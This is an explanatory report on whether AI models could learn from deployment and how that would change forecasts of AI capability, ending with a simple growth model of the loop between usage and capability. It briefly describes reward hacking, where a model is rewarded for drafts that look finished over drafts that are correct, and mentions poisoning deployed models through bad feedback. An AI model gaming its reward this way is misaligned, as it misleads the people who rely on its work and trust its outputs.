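# Learning from Deployment: How Usage Data Could Change Forecasts of AI Capability

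## What it means for a model to learn from deployment

A model learns from deployment when the work it does for users after its release makes it better at later work. For most AI models in use in 2026, a developer trains, tests and releases a model, then replaces it with a new one some months later. The released model stays the same through the millions of sessions in between, even when users correct it or reject its drafts. If released models learned from these sessions, the pace of AI progress would depend partly on how many people used them and for what. The size of this effect would depend on what exactly a model keeps from its use, and people use "learning" to mean several different things.

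An assistant built on a language model might prepare accounts for several thousand firms. It reads invoices and bank statements, assigns each payment to a category and drafts yearly statements for a human accountant to check. For one client, a chain of bakeries, it records a large payment to an engineering company, Hartley, as a purchase of new equipment. The bakery's accountant changes this to a running cost because Hartley repairs the old ovens. The assistant's design determines what it keeps from that correction.

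### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numerical weights that determine how strongly each unit in the network influences the others. Training adjusts those weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs the network over a static corpus (a body of text fixed in advance, such as web pages and books) and adjusts the weights so that the network gets a little better at predicting each next fragment of text. The accounting assistant would get its general knowledge of bookkeeping during pretraining. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a much smaller set of examples that people have written or rated, so that the model answers a request instead of continuing its text.

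Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, a program or a human grader gives each attempt a score, called the reward signal, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Many of the tasks are simulations. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) described a supply chain of companies that build practice environments for the AI laboratories, with tasks such as navigating a web browser or writing a financial model in Excel.

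All of this happens before release. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, by Dong, Ye and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2026), calls the resulting model a "static artifact" that can only be as good as the data and environments its developer prepared. The bakery's ledger, for example, contains oddities that the designers of a simulated ledger did not think of.

### Why the weights then stay fixed

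The obvious remedy would be to keep training the model after release on what users do with it. The best-known obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. A network's knowledge is spread across all its weights, so teaching it a new task also changes weights that old tasks rely on. If the developer spent a month training the assistant only on restaurant accounts, it might get much worse at handling construction contracts. Researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, it persists in modern language models, with some evidence that larger ones forget more.

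Developers can limit forgetting by mixing old data in with the new. Transformer also states that updating a model means retraining it on everything it had already learned, which seems too strong, because a developer can continue from the existing weights and replay only some of the older data. Replay still requires stored data, however. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied a case at Bosch where machines produce too much sensor data to store and retrain on repeatedly. The prediction models had to handle 25 product configurations introduced over five years. Methods designed to prevent forgetting cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to the alternatives, which included plain fine-tuning. So forgetting is manageable in at least one narrow industrial setting, but these were not language models and the result may not carry over to them.

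Specialists disagree about how serious the problem is. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, calls it "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning (lasting improvement from new experience without loss of the old), told the publication Transformer that a recent Google design, which many had hailed as a breakthrough, probably just made the model forget a little less.

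Even if models could learn without forgetting, developers would still have reasons to keep their weights fixed. A developer can test a checkpoint, a saved version of the weights, before releasing it and return to it if a later one causes problems. If a model changed with every user's reaction, people could also sabotage it by supplying enough bad feedback. Gradient Flow's 2026 newsletter article *Continual Learning Is Arriving in Pieces* describes trust as being as much of an obstacle as tooling. It says companies need answers on privacy, poisoned data, auditing and rollback before they let a deployed model alter itself routinely.

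### Four kinds of learning from use

Learning within one session needs no training. A model works from a context window, which is the text it can take in at once. The largest windows hold one to two million tokens (words or parts of words), and two million is roughly 25 novels. Whatever the accountant types there affects the rest of the session, so after the correction the assistant would book every further Hartley payment in that session as a repair, but it would make the same mistake in the next session.

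Written memory carries the correction into later sessions. The assistant saves a line to a file, "Hartley: oven repairs", and the software puts that line into the context window when the bakery's next session starts. The model's weights do not change. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) explains that choosing what to write down is difficult because the model has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, partly addresses this with a process it calls "dreaming", in which the model uses idle time to reread its logs, correct faulty notes and reorganise the rest.

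*Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on that work, compares two Claude models playing the video game Pokémon Red. The older model noted down nearly everything, filled 413 files in 10,000 steps and won one of the game's badges. The newer one kept nine files of strategy and tested rules, and won four. The newer model is also a better player, so the comparison does not isolate the value of good notes. A second episode shows more clearly how a note can affect play. Claude had recorded a building's position wrongly and kept falling into the same trap because it relied on that note, until a round of dreaming checked the note against the original log and fixed it. A wrong line about Hartley could likewise cause the same error in the bakery's books year after year.

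There may also be a limit to what notes can teach. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares learning from them to a line of music students, each of whom picks up a saxophone for the first time after reading the notes of everyone before. Patel argues in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that no text would let the last student play well on the first attempt. A note is enough to pass on a fact, such as who repairs the ovens, but it may not be enough to pass on an experienced bookkeeper's judgement.

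The third option is to update the weights for one customer. The developer trains a private version of the model on the bakery's past ledgers and the corrections to them. That version would book Hartley correctly without a note, and might also learn habits nobody wrote down, such as how the chain splits a flour delivery among its shops. A popular technique, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones. It is cheap but suits small adjustments better than large new skills. A full private set of weights costs more to run, because AI chips are efficient only when they serve many requests from the same weights at once. Patel estimates that DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, needs more than 2,400 simultaneous requests to run efficiently, and that an individual with a private full set might pay a hundredfold penalty or more. On those figures, a multinational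 could have its own full set, but the bakery would have to use LoRA.

Finally, the developer can pool corrections from all the firms and train the shared model on them. From thousands of similar corrections, the model should learn how an invoice for a repair generally differs from one for a new machine. It should not retain the name Hartley, which is of no use here. A firm that signed up next year would have the benefit of this training on its first day. Patel thinks that merging many users' versions into one model may be technically harder than updating each separately, although he expects a solution in time. The accounts example suggests some of the difficulties. Firms treat the same purchase differently for good reasons. If one writes off a laptop at once and another spreads the cost over three years, an average of their corrections would suit neither. Some clients' corrections are wrong,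 and the shared model must not reveal one client's suppliers to another.

Economists distinguish within-user learning, which covers the notes and the private weights, from across-user learning, which is the pooling. Pooling matters most for forecasts because only pooling makes the assistant better for one firm when another firm uses it. Loose use of the word "learning" obscures this distinction. Gradient Flow counts memory files and self-revised instructions as continual learning if the improvement lasts, whereas Transformer reserves "learning" for changes to weights. Some of the dispute over whether continual learning has already arrived is therefore about what the word means.

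### What signals use produces

Training on use requires some record of what went well. Users of the accounting assistant would leave four kinds:

1. Explicit ratings, such as a thumbs-up on a draft. These are easy to process, but they depend on people taking the trouble, and they measure how the draft looked on the day.
2. Edits, kept or undone. If the accountant changes "equipment" to "repairs", the log holds both the error and its replacement. If the accountant leaves a line alone, it may be right, or nobody may have read it.
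3. Follow-up complaints, such as a message a week later that the tax total does not match the bank. These reveal a failure without necessarily locating it.
4. Task outcomes. The books balance or they do not, and the tax office accepts the return or queries it, perhaps a year later.

Gradient Flow finds the clearest feedback in technical work, where code compiles or fails and a developer accepts a patch or rewrites it. It also finds fairly clear outcomes in customer support, where staff can see which cases had to go to a human. Accounting is somewhere in the middle. A program can check that the columns add up, but whether an oven part counts as a repair is a judgement, so accounts that balance can still be wrong.

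Most logs therefore contain no clear reward. Standard reinforcement learning needs a number for each attempt, but as Dong and colleagues observe, real use mostly returns words, such as an error message, a description of what happened or a remark from the user. Building a scoring program for every new workplace is impractical. The developer also has no access to the user's systems, so it cannot rerun the bakery's year-end with a different choice and compare the results. Using a crude substitute for the missing reward can lead to reward hacking, which is behaviour that raises the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. For example, if training rewarded every draft that the accountant accepted without changes, it would favour drafts that look finished over drafts that are correct.

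### Silver and Sutton's proposal

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) proposed that experience should replace human data as the main source of learning. They argue that imitating people cannot take a model far beyond what people know, and that high-quality human data in mathematics, coding and science is running out. In their view, the replacement must be data that improves as the model improves, which the model can only generate by acting. Agents would work continuously over months or years, and their rewards would come from measured effects such as exam results, costs or heart rates instead of an expert's opinion of the answer. Users' satisfaction would adjust which measurements counted. The main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started from about a hundred thousand human-made formal proofs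 and generated a hundred million more by practising against a proof checker. The example is impressive but convenient, because a proof checker gives a definite result for every attempt and no customer has to be involved. Experience in this sense includes simulators and laboratory instruments, so deployment experience, the record of what a released model did for users and how it turned out, is only one part of what they had in mind.

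### The data flywheel and its weak links

Businesses have their own version of the idea. A data flywheel is a loop in which a better product draws more use, use yields data, and the data improves the product. For the accounting assistant, each link could fail:

1. A better model may not draw more use. In *How will OpenAI compete?*, from February 2026, the analyst Benedict Evans notes that 80% of ChatGPT's users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, under three a day, and argues that most people do not notice the differences between models. Accountants who work with the assistant all day presumably would.
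2. More use may not yield data that the developer can train on. Firms guard their ledgers. Patel expects developers to respond with subsidies for clients who allow training, or by withholding their best models from those who refuse.
3. More data may contain little that is new. The ten-thousandth electricity bill teaches nothing that the first thousand did not, and a log without a clear outcome may teach nothing at all.
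4. Training on the data may not improve the shared model. It may forget construction while it learns restaurants, or absorb clients' mistakes.

For the loop to work, the improvement must also reach people who did not supply the data. Evans calls memory "stickiness, not a network effect". The bakery's file of notes gives it a good reason to stay but doesn't give a florist a reason to join.

### What developers offer in late 2026

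Learning within a session is standard, and written memory is now an ordinary consumer feature. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how written memory developed in ChatGPT. In April 2024, ChatGPT began to save facts, mostly when users asked it to. A year later, a background process began to draw on past chats without users asking. In June 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a more capable version, first to paying users in the United States. This version can change "going to Singapore in July" to "went to Singapore" after the trip.

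Some companies let a customer update a model's weights for its own use, but OpenAI is phasing this service out. In 2025 it let outside developers make private versions of its o4-mini reasoning model, VentureBeat reported. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page shows that the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on 7 May 2026 and will accept no new training jobs from existing customers after 6 January 2027. Versions already trained will run until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. Microsoft (2026) was still expanding its own fine-tuning service in April, and Tessl, a software vendor, wrote after OpenAI's announcement that businesses could still fine-tune Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude through cloud platforms. In all these services the customer prepares the examples and orders the training, so the bakery's correction would not change the weights automatically.

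The leading developers do not yet offer pooling as a continuous process. A developer that trains its next release on logs from the last one pools experience, but with a delay of months. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) found that no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use, although the coding company Cursor was already updating a narrower model several times a day. In August 2026 Patel still wrote about such general-purpose models in the future tense. Research is progressing, however. In November, Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, discussed a paper of that name by Jiajun Fan and colleagues, in which a model with 27 billion weights adjusts its own. Downes thought the paper might come to be cited as a turning point. The model was tested on repairing a deliberately broken version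 of itself, which is still a long way from learning bookkeeping from several thousand firms.

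## The argument that deployment experience changes AI forecasts

An AI accounting assistant that learned from its work at several thousand firms would gain several thousand years of bookkeeping experience in one year, while a human accountant gets perhaps forty in a career. Dwarkesh Patel based a forecast on this difference in three essays, from June 2025, December 2025 and August 2026. He expects much of AI's progress to come from models doing ordinary work, whereas forecasters who expect very fast progress usually expect it to come from laboratories, where AI systems would do the research that produces better AI systems. If he is right, the most important date is when models become able to learn on the job, and the speed of progress after that depends on how many jobs they do.

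### Patel's premises

Patel (2025) starts from the premise that people's usefulness at work comes more from their ability to build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements with practice than from their raw intelligence. The December essay illustrates this with a dinner conversation in which a biologist described looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only resembled one. An AI researcher at the table replied that image classification was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel thinks the researcher missed the difficulty. A custom training run for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, then another for its next small task, would cost more than it saved. A job contains a hundred such tasks a day, and they vary between people and from one day to the next.

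Patel's next premise is that models cannot keep skills of this kind. Patel had spent over a hundred hours building podcast tools that tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays, and rated the models five out of ten at these tasks. Human editors got better over time, but the models stayed at five. When Patel and a model wrote an essay together, the model's suggestions became good after about four paragraphs of corrections, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended. Patel concluded that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, had argued on the podcast that even if progress stopped, developers could automate white-collar work within five years just by collecting data on each task.

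The third premise is that copies of a model could merge what each has learned, whereas a person can pass on a skill only by teaching it. One AI would then in effect be learning every job in the world at once. Patel concludes that such a system might soon become a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability in general, without further progress in algorithms. Patel calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion".

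Here, "no further progress in algorithms" means none beyond a method for learning on the job, which would itself be a large algorithmic advance. The conclusion also depends much more on the third premise than on the other two, because without merging there would be thousands of private assistants and no explosion. Merging has to handle conflicts such as the firms' different treatment of a laptop. Patel relays an outline from the researcher Beren Millidge in which specialised agents bring their experience from work back to a central model, which trains on it in batches. The outline doesn't explain how the central model would reconcile that experience.

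Even successful merging might produce something less than Patel describes. A model that had absorbed the habits of every competent bookkeeper, buyer and claims handler would be superhuman in breadth, but the argument gives little basis for judging whether it would exceed the best person in any one of those jobs.

### How the forecast changed

In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2028 an AI would do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing receipts and emailing people for invoices, as well as a competent manager could in a week. He also gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. For example, an AI video editor would understand a channel's audience after six months as well as a human hire would.

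Patel's reasoning for 2032 was loose. Patel saw no obvious way to fit continuous learning into existing models but thought seven years was a long time, since GPT-1, the first of OpenAI's GPT models, had appeared only seven years earlier. Developers had been increasing the computation used to train leading models more than fourfold a year, and Patel argued that this could not continue beyond 2030 because of limits on chips, electricity and money. Patel therefore expected the yearly chance of a breakthrough to fall sharply, so that learning on the job might take much longer if it did not arrive by the early 2030s.

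By December 2025, Patel's forecast date for human-level learning had hardly changed. Patel expected developers to release something they called continual learning in 2026, but thought human-level learning would take another five to ten years of progress (the early to mid-2030s). In June, Patel had predicted a "huge discontinuity" in the value of models, after a broken early version. In December, Patel described a more gradual arrival, comparing it to learning within a session, which GPT-3 demonstrated impressively in 2020 and developers were still improving five years later.

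This gradual arrival was Patel's main reason for expecting no runaway winner. The first developer to make progress would have only a partial solution. Competitors could get a fairly clear idea of how it worked by using the product, and they would soon copy it and improve on it slightly. Patel also expected diminishing returns, perhaps following a power law. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal, the next thousand less, and the millionth might see nothing important that the others had missed. Finally, people had previously predicted runaway advantages from chat users' engagement or from synthetic data, but the three leading developers were still overtaking each other every month or so.

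Patel's August 2026 essay has a different emphasis, predicting that "the returns to being ahead will accelerate" because the best model attracts more work and harder work, which produce more useful feedback. Developers would feel pressure to release their strongest models sooner. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February and released it to the public in June. Under the conditions Patel predicts, that delay would have deprived it of four months of deployment experience. Patel also expects customers to become locked in.

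The two essays can be only partly reconciled. In December Patel was asking who would have the method, and in August what would happen once several developers had it and one had more users. A competitor can copy a method without getting the leader's logs, so the argument about copying is much weaker once deployment experience is the main input. The argument about diminishing returns still holds, because if the millionth consultant teaches the model almost nothing, a developer with a tenth of the leader's users is not far behind.

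The August essay gives no new date for human-level learning. Transformer reported an Anthropic researcher's more optimistic forecast that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. That forecast now looks doubtful. The tax bet is open until the end of 2028.

### Whether missing on-the-job learning is really the bottleneck

AI agents became much more useful in the year and a half after Patel's first essay, without this kind of learning. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) dates the change to the end of 2025, when programmers found that Claude Opus 4.5 could finish sizeable software projects alone. Wiblin found no progress on continual learning that explained the change. More data and computation had made the models less likely to fail at each step, until delegating a well-specified task was quicker than doing it. Revenue rose accordingly.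 Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and in December 2025 Patel had taken the fact that AI revenue was four orders of magnitude lower as a sign of what models lacked. By May 2026 Anthropic alone was earning at a rate of $47 billion a year, which reduces the gap to about three orders of magnitude.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz expected something like this in 2025. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he argued that even models frozen at their level of the time would transform the economy, because people would build around what the models could do. In his view, Patel had invested very little in his tools compared with what is invested in a human employee. An American doctor, for example, needs a college degree, four years of medical school and four years of subsidised residency before being fully useful. Mowshowitz suggested that Patel could have given the model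 a collection of edited paragraphs at the start of each session. When a coding model kept undoing an optimisation because its summary omitted the reason, he thought the obvious fix was to put the reason in a code comment. In response to the example of a saxophone student who has only other students' notes, he was confident that, with enough attempts, he could write a program that made a robot play the instrument.

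That last answer is a partial concession because it replaces learning with engineering, and Patel's complaint about the macrophages was that engineering a solution for each small task costs too much. So the disagreement is about the cost of adapting a model to a job, which falls if AI does the adapting. Mowshowitz was inclined to bet on earlier dates than Patel's for both taxes and learning on the job. The reply also quotes Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, who thought this looked like the kind of limitation that holds until someone finds a trick. Reinforcement learning on a model's written reasoning was an earlier example of such a trick.

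The software evidence is still compatible with Patel's first premise. A commenter on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 post about very large software projects, suggested that AI does well on these projects partly because a manager could split them among a big team of people who knew little about the project. The commenter expected weaker results on work that could not be divided this way. Wiblin makes a related point about METR, an organisation that rates models by how long their tasks take a skilled human. The humans in those comparisons are new to the code they work on. Someone who knew the code well might need far less time, in some cases perhaps a tenth. In those cases, accumulated context would make a worker roughly ten times faster, and models work without that context.

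### Greenblatt's calculation

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, agreed with much of the June 2025 essay but disputed Patel's claim that human learning differs in kind from reinforcement learning. Greenblatt guesses that people at work mostly notice when something went well or badly and adjust, which is close to what reinforcement learning does. Models judge their own work less reliably than people do, especially when training pushes them to satisfy their own judgement, and they learn less from each example, which researchers call lower sample efficiency. Greenblatt considers both differences matters of degree and thinks models are improving on both. He thinks ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably have been enough for Patel's podcast tasks, but nobody had packaged it as an easy feature.

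A calculation shows how much depends on sample efficiency. Greenblatt puts the computation that a human brain performs in a lifetime at perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations and expected training runs of 10²⁷ soon:

10²⁷ ÷ (3 × 10²³) ≈ 3,300

A system that learned as efficiently as the best humans, with as much computation as a brain uses, could therefore fit about 3,300 lifetimes of learning into one such run. A run of 10²⁶ operations would still fit about 330. Greenblatt concludes that matching human learning with brain-level computation would almost immediately produce vastly superhuman AI. As long as that has not happened, models either learn less from each example than the best humans do or use more computation per example than a brain does.

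The calculation supports Patel's idea that humanlike learning would be explosive, but if that learning takes a lot of computation, merging the experience of millions of copies could be slow. The calculation also counts only computation and leaves out the data that three thousand lifetimes of learning would require. The lifetime figure is a rough estimate.

Greenblatt expects developers to make up for poor sample efficiency with many practice environments, a great deal of computation where feedback is scarce, and skills that are learned once and then used by every copy. On this view, AI would automate AI research before it could learn a job as well as the best people do. In mid-2025, Greenblatt's median for very rapid change was about 2032, the same year as Patel's. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt raised the probability of fully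 automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. The median was early 2031 for a weaker milestone, the point at which a developer would lose less by dismissing all its human AI researchers than by going back to the AI of 2020.

Greenblatt's own trials explain both the increase and its limits. Agents completed what looked like three to twelve months of useful work on two very large software projects, where tests could easily check the result. On a research task that depended on choosing good ideas, they made a few days' to slightly more than a week's progress. The agents could make up for bad decisions by iterating when a test could expose the mistakes. Greenblatt found that their judgement in less clear cases was poor and was improving much more slowly than their ability to act as agents. Greenblatt had identified this weakness in self-checking the year before,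 and it would matter at least as much to an agent trying to learn from a bakery's accounts.

### Kokotajlo's shortcut through automated research

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project and co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, agreed with Patel about the problem but expected it to be solved sooner. In June 2025 he put the chance of humanlike learning on the job at 50% by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date. He expected research on algorithms to speed up once AI could write software better than any person, and again when AI took over the rest of the research. Inventions that seemed due in 2032 would then arrive later in the same year. He also expected developers to add a round of fine-tuning every week, and eventually every day, with a growing share of the data coming from real work, rather than wait for an elegant method.

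Patel answered in December that this requires an automated researcher to find an algorithm that people have sought for most of a century, even though the researcher lacks learning abilities that children have. Patel also thought developers must expect models to go on generalising poorly, because they pay to train models to make PowerPoint slides, a skill that automating AI research doesn't require. This second point is weaker than it looks, because customers will pay for good slides today, and a company might sell them regardless of what it expects to happen in 2028.

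Kokotajlo's median for a milestone similar to the superhuman programmer has since moved from early 2028 to late 2029 and then, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), back to mid-2028 because coding agents had improved faster than expected. The largest change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given even odds of this happening before 2029. They revised their forecasts after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If Kokotajlo's reasoning from 2025 still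 holds, learning on the job would follow soon after the superhuman researcher, several years ahead of Patel's date.

How much weight this deserves depends on whether faster research leads to the right discovery. Wiblin cautions that a developer that automated all its staff would still have a fixed supply of chips for experiments. Wiblin also notes that better tools have made some machine learning tasks hundreds of times quicker than a decade ago, yet progress over that decade stayed roughly constant because the problems became harder. Evidence about research judgement is also mixed. Anthropic collected cases in which its researchers had taken a wrong direction, and its Mythos model proposed a better one 64% of the time. Where the researchers had chosen well, the model beat them only 20% of the time. AI models judged both sets of cases. More recently, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland,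 Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) mentioned preliminary tests in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, although on tasks with verifiable answers.

A learning method is only partly verifiable in this sense. A laboratory can measure how quickly a model learns a new programming language or an unfamiliar game, but it needs a real bakery, or a realistic simulation of one, to test whether the same method works on a bakery's accounts.

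### The Goodhart Singularity

Some writers think that no imitation would be good enough. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described in *Import AI 455* his reluctant view that AI research would be automated from end to end and that the future beyond that point would be almost impossible to forecast (Clark, 2026). Three days later, in *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) accepted that AI might automate AI research but denied that superintelligence in other fields would quickly follow. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which states that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed predicts that an AI improving itself inside a data centre would keep getting better at its own tests but then perform disappointingly outside it.

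According to this argument, models become good at what they practise, but developers lack the data models need to practise most kinds of work. The internet holds plenty of writing about how to run a company or negotiate a treaty, but very little record of the steps people took to do so. Reed compares this to training a chess program on chess commentary instead of games. Better sample efficiency would not help, because a model that learns more from each example still needs examples. The data therefore has to come from using models in the real economy, at the pace of that economy. The argument keeps Patel's explosion but rules out reaching it through laboratory work alone.

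Reed gives two reasons why simulation cannot replace deployment. First, an AI that lacks a skill is poorly equipped to judge whether it is improving at that skill. Even in software, Reed notes, the people who maintain the code would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a standard test. The second reason comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Whether a product is good depends on how millions of people respond to it, and even a very intelligent simulator couldn't look up those responses, because they don't exist until somebody offers the product.

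Mathematics is the hardest field to reconcile with the claim that AI needs contact with the economy to gain new abilities. Wiblin describes how, in May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a widely believed conjecture on the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs in a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model was a general language model working without mathematical software. It listed ways the conjecture might fail, eliminated all but one, and made that one work with a technique from a distant branch of mathematics. Most specialists had believed the conjecture and so spent little time trying to refute it. The model found a result they had missed, in a field many of them knew well, without any involvement from customers or markets.

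Reed already makes an exception for programming, where the text is the work itself, and mathematics fits it too. The model had presumably trained on many published proofs, and a proof can be checked without input from the public. The result is therefore compatible with Reed's argument, but it widens the exception. Any field that leaves a written record of the actual work, and where success can be checked, might advance a long way inside a data centre. That could include much of AI research.

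Evidence from simulated business supports Reed. In Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine. Wiblin reports that the best models' final balance rose from about $1,000 to about $10,000 in a year, while the test's creators think a good human player could exceed $60,000. The best strategy is apparently to talk suppliers into providing nearly free stock and sell only high-margin goods, such as family-sized bags of crisps. A model trained until it mastered this test would have learned the simulator's quirks as well as some business skills. AI has done worse at running real shops. The company Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a café in Stockholm, where it hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that could not cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. New cafés often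 lose money under human managers too, so the egg order may be better evidence of the AI's weaknesses than the falling balance.

OpenAI's GDPval test, which uses well-defined tasks from 44 professions, seems to support the opposite conclusion. The best models beat human professionals about 40% of the time in September 2025, and by mid-2026 graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. However, people graded the 2025 results and AI models graded the 2026 results, which is the situation Reed warns about. Wiblin still thinks the improvement is real, because AI graders had preferred the human work less than a year earlier.

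Models have also become better at running shops and organising events without retraining on those activities. Wiblin describes this as going from catastrophic failure to mere failure, and says nobody can measure whether untidy work is catching up with tidy work or falling further behind. Any such progress counts against Reed's strongest wording, that the relevant data will become available only through deployment. So do some other ways of getting data that Reed mentions. A developer can learn from its own staff's legal and marketing work, or build a factory and record the people in it, though that would be slow and expensive.

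Reed argues that a laboratory could not perfect a superb learning algorithm in private and then release it, because nobody could tell a good algorithm from a bad one without a wide range of real problems. But the algorithm would only have to be good enough on release to start learning from users, after which Patel's process could take over. It is also uncertain how slow that process would be. One reader of Reed's essay asked whether online software services might be an easy industry to enter, with plenty of training data at low cost. Reed's case is strongest for work whose success depends on other people's reactions over months, because a developer can't know that a model has become good at such work until the model has done some of it.

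The table compares what the five views imply. If an author gave no date for rapid growth, the table shows the nearest milestone that the author dated.

| View | Start | Speed | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | Humanlike learning on the job: even odds by 2032 (June 2025); early to mid-2030s (December 2025) | Gradual arrival, then rapid growth as copies pool experience, with less gained from each extra copy | Across the economy |
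| Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher: probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown (November 2026) | Very fast, with learning on the job soon after research is automated | Inside laboratories first |
| Greenblatt | Losing human AI researchers costs less than losing modern AI: median early 2031 (spring 2026) | About 1.75 years from there to AI that beats top experts, if the milestone comes before 2035 | Inside laboratories first, then many copies at work |
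| Mowshowitz | Learning on the job before 2032; large economic effects need not wait for it | Continuous gains as people build tools around models; very strange years by 2029 or 2030 if AI can do taxes in 2028 | Laboratories, and any business that invests in adapting models |
| Reed | No date | As slow as real deployment and data collection, except in fields such as programming | Across the economy, probably one industry at a time |

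## A simple mathematical model of the usage and capability loop

In December 2025 Patel expected diminishing returns from deployment, but in August 2026 Patel expected the returns to being ahead to accelerate. Three short equations help show what would have to be true for either forecast to be right. They connect an AI model's quality, how much people use it and the data their use produces. They leave out better algorithms, more chips and the delay before new data reaches a released model, so they cannot predict dates. But they show how the choice between slow and runaway growth in the loop depends on the size of two numbers.

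### The three equations

Let D stand for the stock of useful data, Q for the model's quality, U for the amount of use and t for time:

Q = D^a

U = Q^b

dD/dt = kU

The first equation is a learning curve. Its exponent a, the returns exponent, is roughly the percentage rise in quality from 1% more data. If a is below 1, each extra unit of data adds less quality than the one before. In the second equation, b is the usage elasticity, the percentage rise in use that follows a 1% rise in quality. If accountants send the assistant 2% more work whenever it gets 1% better, b is 2. The third equation gives the rate at which new data arrives. Its constant k is the amount of usable data per unit of use, and it is small if most firms keep their ledgers private or most logs have no clear outcome.

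The loop can be modeled with a weaker assumption than a power law. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) assumes only that more data always helps and that beyond some point each addition helps less. Many of the experiments it reviews fit a power law, but some fit a logarithmic curve better.

Putting the first two equations into the third gives

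dD/dt = kD^(ab)

so the growth of the data depends on the product ab. This product is the percentage rise in use that follows from 1% more data, with quality as the link between them.

### When the loop runs away

If ab is below 1, the solution is

D^(1−ab) = D₀^(1−ab) + (1−ab)kt

where D₀ is the stock at the start. After a while the starting stock hardly matters and D grows as t^(1/(1−ab)). This is polynomial growth. The stock grows by more each year, but its percentage growth keeps falling.

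If ab is exactly 1, then 1% more data brings 1% more use, and the data grows exponentially at a constant percentage rate. If ab is above 1, the percentage rate itself rises, and the stock of data in the model becomes infinite after 1/((ab−1)g) years, where g is the initial growth rate. With ab at 1.2 and data initially growing by 50% a year, this takes ten years. The stock would be 32 times its original size after five years and 100,000 times after nine. No real stock of data becomes infinite, so one of the equations must fail before then.

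The second equation is the most likely to fail, because firms have a limited number of accounts to prepare. Once use stops rising, data accumulates at a steady rate and quality grows as t^a. Since a is below 1 in any plausible case, the growth of quality then slows, even if its earlier growth was explosive.

| Condition | Data over time | Quality over time |
|---|---|---|
| ab below 1 | t^(1/(1−ab)) | t^(a/(1−ab)) |
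| ab equal to 1 | Exponential | Exponential, at a times the growth rate of data |
| ab above 1 | Infinite on a finite date | Infinite on the same date |
| Use has stopped rising | In proportion to t | t^a |

Data can accelerate while quality slows down. In the top row of the table, quality accelerates only if a/(1−ab) is greater than 1, which is the same as

a(1 + b) > 1

With a at 0.1, b would have to be above 9. Each 1% improvement would have to bring in more than 9% extra work.

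The same equations apply to Patel's claim about being ahead. If two developers differ only in their starting data, the leader's proportional advantage shrinks when ab is below 1 and widens when ab is above 1, at least until they begin taking each other's customers. Patel's August forecast therefore requires a much stronger loop than his December forecast.

### A worked case

Suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.1 and b is 2. Doubling the data raises quality by about 7%, since 2^0.1 is about 1.07. Ten times the data raises it by about 26%, and doubling quality would take 1,024 times the data.

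The product ab is 0.2, so data grows as t^1.25 and quality as t^0.125. If the accounting assistant has been learning for one year, its quality will be about 33% higher nine years later and will take until year 256 to double. Had use stayed constant from the start, the gain over the same nine years would have been 26%. The feedback from quality to use therefore adds only seven percentage points, and most of the improvement comes from the assistant continuing to work.

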